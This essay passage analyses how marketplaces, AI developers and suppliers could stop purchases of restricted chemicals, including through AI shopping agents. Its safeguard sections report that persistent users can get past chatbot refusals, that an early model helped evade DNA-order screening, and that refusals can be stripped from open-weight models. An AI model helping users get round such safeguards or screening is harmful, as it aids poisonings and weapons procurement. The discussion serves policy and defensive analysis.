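Many retailers respond to the problem by blocking agents. The firm Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands didn't let an AI assistant complete a purchase, 凤凰网 reports. Amazon blocks Muse and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) notes that other sites have accepted agents.

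A ban on shopping agents is easy to justify for restricted materials, since few people buy them and most can spare the time to place the order themselves. Across a whole site, a ban most easily blocks the agents that identify themselves as software, so those that remain may be disproportionately the ones that look like people. A marketplace that wants to know when software is shopping therefore has to give the companies that run agents a reason to disclose them.

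Several companies are working on alternatives. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a cybersecurity firm that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Muse and Instinct. American Express plans to protect customers against mistaken charges by eligible registered agents, which would give agent companies a commercial reason to register. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents from acting for its customers, and the retailer Best Buy disclaims responsibility for agents' errors in its terms.

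Agents could also order through a commerce protocol, a standard way for an agent and a shop to exchange purchase details. The protocol could carry proof of which agent is ordering and a request for any documents the shop needs. Forter found that only 20% of agent orders went through such a protocol in the week of Black Friday. Chinese platforms more often build an assistant into their own site or connect the site directly to an outside agent, and their own systems handle the goods, delivery and after-sales service. This should let platforms keep more information about their customers, but it also gives large platforms more control over which assistants people can use.

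A seller who knows that an order came from Muse still doesn't know which of its 10 million users wanted the product. For a restricted material, the seller needs to know who will receive it and whether that person is allowed to have it. The seller also needs evidence that the person approved this particular order, because otherwise the customer can blame the agent and the agent's developer can blame the customer. Registration alone doesn't provide any of this information, though a registered agent could.

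The simplest rule would let an agent find a restricted material and add it to the basket, then require the user to take over, confirm the product, state its purpose and show a licence if the law demanded one. eBay already has a similar ban on agents buying "without human review", but it covers every kind of product. Limiting the requirement to restricted materials would not affect most shoppers, and marketplaces wouldn't have to collect identity documents from people whose agents are buying unrestricted goods such as windscreen wipers.

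## Safeguards in AI systems and information sharing between companies

An AI developer may be able to stop an attempt to buy a restricted material before it reaches a marketplace. The largest developers set rules for users, train their models to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with separate software, review accounts, give vetted professionals wider access and occasionally alert the police. Most published tests of these safeguards concern biological weapons and provide little evidence about ordinary purchases of drug or explosives precursors. Developers and marketplaces can also rarely connect what a person asks a chatbot with what that person goes on to buy, because each usually sees only one of the two. Companies could close some of these gaps by sharing information, though this would usually reduce customers' privacy.

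### Usage rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars people from using its models to illegally acquire or sell controlled or regulated substances, to acquire weapons by circumventing licensing or export controls, or to acquire the precursors of chemical weapons or explosives. The rule on precursors omits the word "illegally", but it appears under a heading about developing weapons, so it presumably doesn't apply to a laboratory's routine orders.

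Other parts of Anthropic's policy prohibit deceptions that buyer and seller verification is meant to catch, such as forged licences and false professional credentials. The policy also bars users from circumventing other platforms' terms. Because eBay's user agreement prohibits buy-for-me agents, anyone who used Anthropic's Claude to place orders there without permission would apparently break both companies' rules. Anthropic holds users responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy and forbids them from passing off an AI system as a human.

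Other developers' rules are broadly similar. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited using its services to procure, develop or use weapons, or for illicit goods. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited content such as instructions for accessing illegal or regulated substances. Meta's policy for its Llama 3 models banned uses related to illegal weapons and controlled substances.

A written rule is unlikely to deter somebody planning a poisoning, but it gives the developer clear grounds for closing an account. A business that builds a shopping agent on the model can also learn from the rule what its customers may not do.

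### Refusal training

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests or to answer only the safe part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the model refuses a wider range of questions that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose if OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. It also applies stricter limits when a user seems to be under 18, including on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These limits might help to prevent injuries like those of the two Chinese boys hurt by chemicals they had bought online, although chemicals are not necessarily age-restricted.

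A conversation can be dangerous even if no single question in it is. For example, a user might ask about a product's properties, then about delivery times, then about a family member's routine. OpenAI tests its model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole exchange, and it reports significant gains on these tests. A separate OpenAI system combines warning signs from several conversations. But neither safeguard can use information that the user gave to another company's chatbot or typed into a search engine.

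Persistence is another problem, because a user who gets a refusal can try again. OpenAI therefore also measures whether the model withstands a whole series of attempts, counting it as successful only if it never gives unsafe help. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The true figure would probably be lower because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next. Still, GAO's investigators got what they wanted from one company's model despite many refusals.

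A new model may also be less resistant to manipulation than its predecessor. OpenAI adjusted how readily its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, refuse high-risk requests after finding that they were easier to manipulate, according to the system card excerpts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

An outside test found a more serious lapse during the same model's development. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. This screening is probably the closest equivalent to a marketplace control in the published tests of AI models. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tests whether a model will help someone evade it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version of the model, with its biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused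 all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

Versions with the full set of public safeguards blocked every request during testing, so the lapse would not have affected ordinary users. But classifiers can fail, and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the model's own refusals are the main protection left. The episode is good evidence for having outsiders test each layer separately, since a test of the finished product would not have revealed the problem.

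### Classifiers and the weaker model behind them

A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the main model writes. It can block a conversation even if the main model would have answered. Amazon made several changes after its trial of attack planning, including an update to this kind of moderation system.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company screened requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic initially set the classifier to catch almost every biology question, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users. It did so because it considered the possible misuse catastrophic, and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

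Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This is a large improvement for people asking about symptoms or studying for an exam, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. If 1,000 requests used to trigger the classifier and ten of them were harmful, the roughly 150 that still trigger it could include all ten or only a few. Anthropic states that the classifier still "generally" catches harmful content, but doesn't give a rate.

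Sending a request to a weaker model makes most sense when the danger lies in difficult science. It probably does much less to prevent help with a purchase, since Opus 5, the weaker model, can surely also write a message to a supplier. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, so the arrangement still depends on the weaker model's safeguards.

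### Accounts and verified professionals

A developer that detects misuse can act against the account as well as the conversation. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Under its policy, a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule. This is sensible because a classifier with a wide safety margin will block many innocent people. A banned user may return under another name, though, and the developer then faces the same problem as a marketplace trying to recognise a seller it has removed.

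Some developers offer professionals access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Like a precursor licence, verification replaces a guess about the user's intentions with evidence about their identity and work. Under either system, a properly verified person may still have bad intentions.

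Some people with good reasons to ask about dangerous substances may find it hard to get verified. In August 2026 Fable still sent requests involving toxicology to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A university laboratory could apply for wider access, but a community pharmacist checking whether a customer has taken a dangerous combination of medicines may not have time to apply, and a small charity that warns drug users about contaminated supplies may not count as a biomedical research organisation.

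Marketplace moderators face a similar difficulty, because they need to know what a suspicious listing means, and a prospective buyer may ask exactly the same question. A developer could give a moderation team a verified account on which the assistant explains terms but doesn't help with purchases. This exception would be narrower than the one a research laboratory needs and should carry less risk.

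### ChatGPT, poisons and the police

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026) summarises the newspaper's account in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company said it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

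The account is strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed in 2025, but weaker evidence about current models, which have different training and classifiers. It doesn't show how many of the users intended to poison anyone, or whether any of them bought the ingredients. Some could have been novelists, students or people testing the chatbot, and others may have been thinking of harming themselves.

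If OpenAI reported every flagged user to the police, most of the reports could be mistaken. In August 2025, the company said ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Suppose that 500 of them were asking for help to make a poison, and that a detector caught all 500 but also wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 7,000 people by mistake, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Sending every alert to the police would make the serious cases hard to find and could put thousands of innocent people in police files.

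But human reviewers had already examined the cases in the Journal's account, so the company was no longer relying on an automatic alert. A conversation that names an intended victim or describes a completed purchase seems serious enough to report, even if the user might be inventing it. For someone who appears suicidal, a referral to a crisis service may be more useful than one to a police unit that investigates poisoning. OpenAI's "credible" standard allows for these distinctions. If the company published an annual count of the cases it reviewed and referred, outsiders could judge whether it applies the standard well.

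Anthropic promises in its policy to tell the authorities about child sexual abuse material and children at imminent risk of abuse. It makes no similar promise about poisons or explosives. The company may still refer such cases, but users and the public can't tell from the policy when it would. EU marketplaces, by contrast, have a legal duty to report suspicious transactions in explosives precursors.

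### What system cards measure

Anthropic's system cards use two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty.

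*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of that judgment, describes the lower level, CB-1, as help to "create, obtain, and deploy" known weapons, which includes procurement. But Anthropic already assumes that its strongest models have reached this level, so it now concentrates on testing how much its models help experts. That focus is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs stronger protection, but it gives the company less reason to find out how much the model would help with purchasing.

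*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes teams working with Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

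No report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model did not reach CB-2. These results are useful evidence about scientific research, but the time savings are estimates rather than comparisons with a group that worked without the model. The results also don't measure whether a supplier would have accepted an order.

At least some system cards give less space to chemical risks than to biological ones. The contents list of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card has one subsection on chemical evaluations and mitigations, but every result it lists is biological. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as "High" for biological and chemical capability together, but in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings for the tests behind the High and Critical levels mention only biological capabilities. None of these headings mentions procurement, although a broader test could include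 purchasing.

Earlier tests described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came somewhat closer. They included trials of bioweapons acquisition and a test of DNA-order screening. In the acquisition trials, people wrote plans for obtaining an entire weapon, so a higher score could come from better science, better purchasing or both.

AI systems probably have weaker safeguards for ordinary drug and explosives precursors than for biological weapons. Usage rules cover these precursors, and refusal training should too, but the dedicated real-time safeguards Anthropic describes for Fable cover biology and cybersecurity, and its CB levels don't include drug production or conventional explosives. Developers have good reason to put most of their effort into preventing the misuse of AI for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but marketplaces deal far more often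 with less extreme cases. System cards would be much more useful to marketplaces if they reported refusal rates for drug precursors, explosives precursors and poisons separately instead of as an average over all chemical questions.

A developer could also test procurement without ordering anything. Graders could act as suppliers, question each buyer and decide whether to accept the order. Some buyers would have a chatbot and others only a search engine. The test should also include honest buyers, because a supplier who rejected everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. The developer could then publish the difference in acceptance rates while keeping the conversations confidential.

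### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards require the developer to run the model. When somebody runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no account to review and no conversation to refer to the police. That person can also leave out any separate classifier. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but Pearl notes that people can modify a model to remove its refusals.

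The underlying capability may be considerable. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which scored well on the DNA-screening test that the public version refused to attempt. OpenAI hasn't released that version, but an open-weight model with similar abilities would pose a similar risk if someone removed its refusals.

Pearl, a journalist, guesses that an uncensored counterpart to today's most worrying models could be about two years away, but adds that techniques for making refusals harder to remove are also improving. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This may not do much to stop models from helping with purchases, because drafting an order takes general knowledge of business, which nobody could remove without making a model much less useful.

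Open-weight models are a strong reason not to rely on chatbot refusals alone. Refusals still have some value, because many people will use the most convenient chatbot, and someone acting on impulse may not look for another. For a more determined buyer, checks by the seller, marketplace and courier matter more, since they work the same way whichever model the buyer used.

### The wildlife coalition

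Online marketplaces already work together against the illegal wildlife trade. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online began in 2018 and now has 41 member companies with more than 50 platforms. Members share what they learn about detection, train staff and try to align their policies. They hope to stop traffickers from moving to another site when one improves its controls.

Members of the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online had blocked or removed 63.3 million prohibited listings and suspected sellers by the end of 2025, according to the coalition's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild*. The total reported in 2024 was 24.1 million, so members added 39.2 million in roughly a year, more than in all previous years combined. The coalition attributes much of the increase to new AI detection at companies such as Alibaba and Meta.

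These figures come from the companies themselves and are weak evidence that trafficking has fallen. As with eBay's totals, a rise could reflect better detection or more attempted sales. It could also reflect better counting, since many of the companies weren't recording wildlife removals separately when the coalition began. A single seller who posts the same item 100 times might add 100 to the total. eBay's count of 1.8 million wildlife listings in 2025 would account for less than 5% of the year's increase, so a few other companies may be responsible for most of it.

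The Chinese technology company Baidu and the conservation charity IFAW built a program that recognises 34 species and products. It screened 430,000 suspicious images, identified 40,000 as showing the target products, and contributed to the removal of 15,000 illegal posts, or about one post for every 29 images screened. Baidu's average identification accuracy of 86% doesn't show how many illegal posts the program missed, because it is neither precision nor recall.

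Volunteers look for listings that software misses. They have found tens of thousands of suspicious listings and hundreds of new evasion tactics and search terms, which the coalition uses to train another AI model. Their reports could also help estimate the software's recall, the share of prohibited listings it catches. If volunteers searched without knowing what the software had flagged, and it had already caught 60 of the 100 prohibited listings they found, its recall would be about 60%. The estimate would be too high if volunteers and software both tended to find the obvious listings.

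The coalition doesn't publish the cost of this work. Its members need staff and software, and eBay has had to train a separate image model for each of several wildlife products. The privacy risk is fairly small if companies share only search terms, product photographs and training advice, but it grows if they exchange the names of suspected sellers, some of whom may have done nothing wrong.

A similar group for restricted materials could make good use of names and registry numbers but would get less from pictures, since chemicals are harder to recognise than ivory. The INCB's list of opioids with no known legitimate use is a closer precedent, because it has already helped one marketplace remove listings. The group could start with chemicals that likewise have no known legitimate use, because removing them would not harm lawful buyers.

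### Shared reports between suppliers

A supplier that refuses a suspicious order may have no way to warn the next supplier the buyer approaches. If five suppliers sell the same product and each has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous order and refusing it, a buyer who tries them one after another has about a 97% chance of succeeding. If the first refusal alerts the others and raises their chance of refusing to 90%, the buyer's overall chance of success falls to about 67%.

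This is a large improvement, but the buyer still succeeds in two-thirds of cases, mostly because the first supplier often accepts the order and so sends no warning. The calculation assumes that the buyer uses the same identity each time and that the other suppliers read the alert in time. The figures are invented, and a realistic estimate would need test purchases from suppliers with and without a warning system.

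Sharing raw reports could do a lot of harm to innocent customers. The Dutch police team forwarded less than a quarter of its registered reports for investigation. If every report had gone straight to other suppliers, they would also have received the rest, some of which would have concerned people like the cleaners who bought in bulk across the border. A mistake by one shop could then prevent a customer from buying anywhere.

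Suppliers could share warnings about methods and products freely, as long as they left out customers' names. The national contact points that already receive suspicious-transaction reports seem better placed to decide who should receive warnings about individuals. They can compare a report with police information, pass it only to suppliers of the relevant product, and withdraw it if the purchase proves lawful. This would be slower than direct sharing, and contact points would need more staff. Customers should also be able to challenge a warning about them, and warnings should expire.

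The European licensing system already includes a more limited kind of sharing. The buyer carries the record of earlier sales on the licence, so companies don't have to build a common database of customers. But the system covers only licensed private buyers, and it depends on every seller recording the sale on the licence.

### Combinations of purchases

A marketplace can also look for purchases that are ordinary on their own but that customers rarely make together for a lawful purpose. The eBay pill-press case is the best evidence for doing this.

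Most combinations will be less conclusive. Suppose a marketplace has 10 million customers, of whom one in 1,000 buys product A and one in 1,000 buys product B. If the two purchases are unrelated, only about ten people will buy both. But people often buy two products together because a hobby or trade uses both. If 5% of the people who buy A also buy B for that reason, about 500 lawful customers will buy both. If five other customers bought the pair for a harmful purpose, only about 1% of the alerts would identify a harmful purchase.

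Buyer verification could improve precision considerably. If the marketplace had already confirmed that 450 of the 500 lawful customers worked in a relevant trade, reviewers would have 55 people left to review, and precision would rise to about 9%. Reviewers could then ask the remaining customers about their purpose before deciding whether to report anyone. A dangerous customer with a genuine trade account would pass this check, so the marketplace would still need to review individual orders.

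Choosing the combinations is difficult too. A list of 200 products contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Software can find the unusual ones, but a specialist has to judge which are worrying. The list would need protection, since publishing it would give dangerous people information they might not have. A small marketplace would therefore need help from an authority that could run the check for it or supply the list under strict conditions.

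The method also misses purchases that a customer makes on different sites. If customers chose at random among four marketplaces for each purchase, only a quarter of those who bought both products would buy them on the same site. To find the rest, companies would have to compare records, which is much more intrusive than scanning listings. Cryptographic matching can reduce the exposure by letting two companies learn which customers appear on both their lists without revealing the others. But it requires identifiers that match, and such a system would be expensive to build and audit.

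Companies that use a commercial AI model for this work may also have to follow its developer's rules. Anthropic allows content moderation, which should cover scanning listings, but it prohibits rating individuals' trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent. A marketplace that used Claude to give every customer a secret risk score would probably break that rule.

The least intrusive form of monitoring would examine only purchases of listed products within one marketplace, delete the records after a fixed period and have a person review every match. The marketplace could tell customers about the monitoring without revealing which combinations of products it looks for. It could also test the system with invented purchase histories, some resembling past criminal cases and many more resembling lawful trades. This would let it estimate recall and false alarms before examining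 any real customer's purchases.
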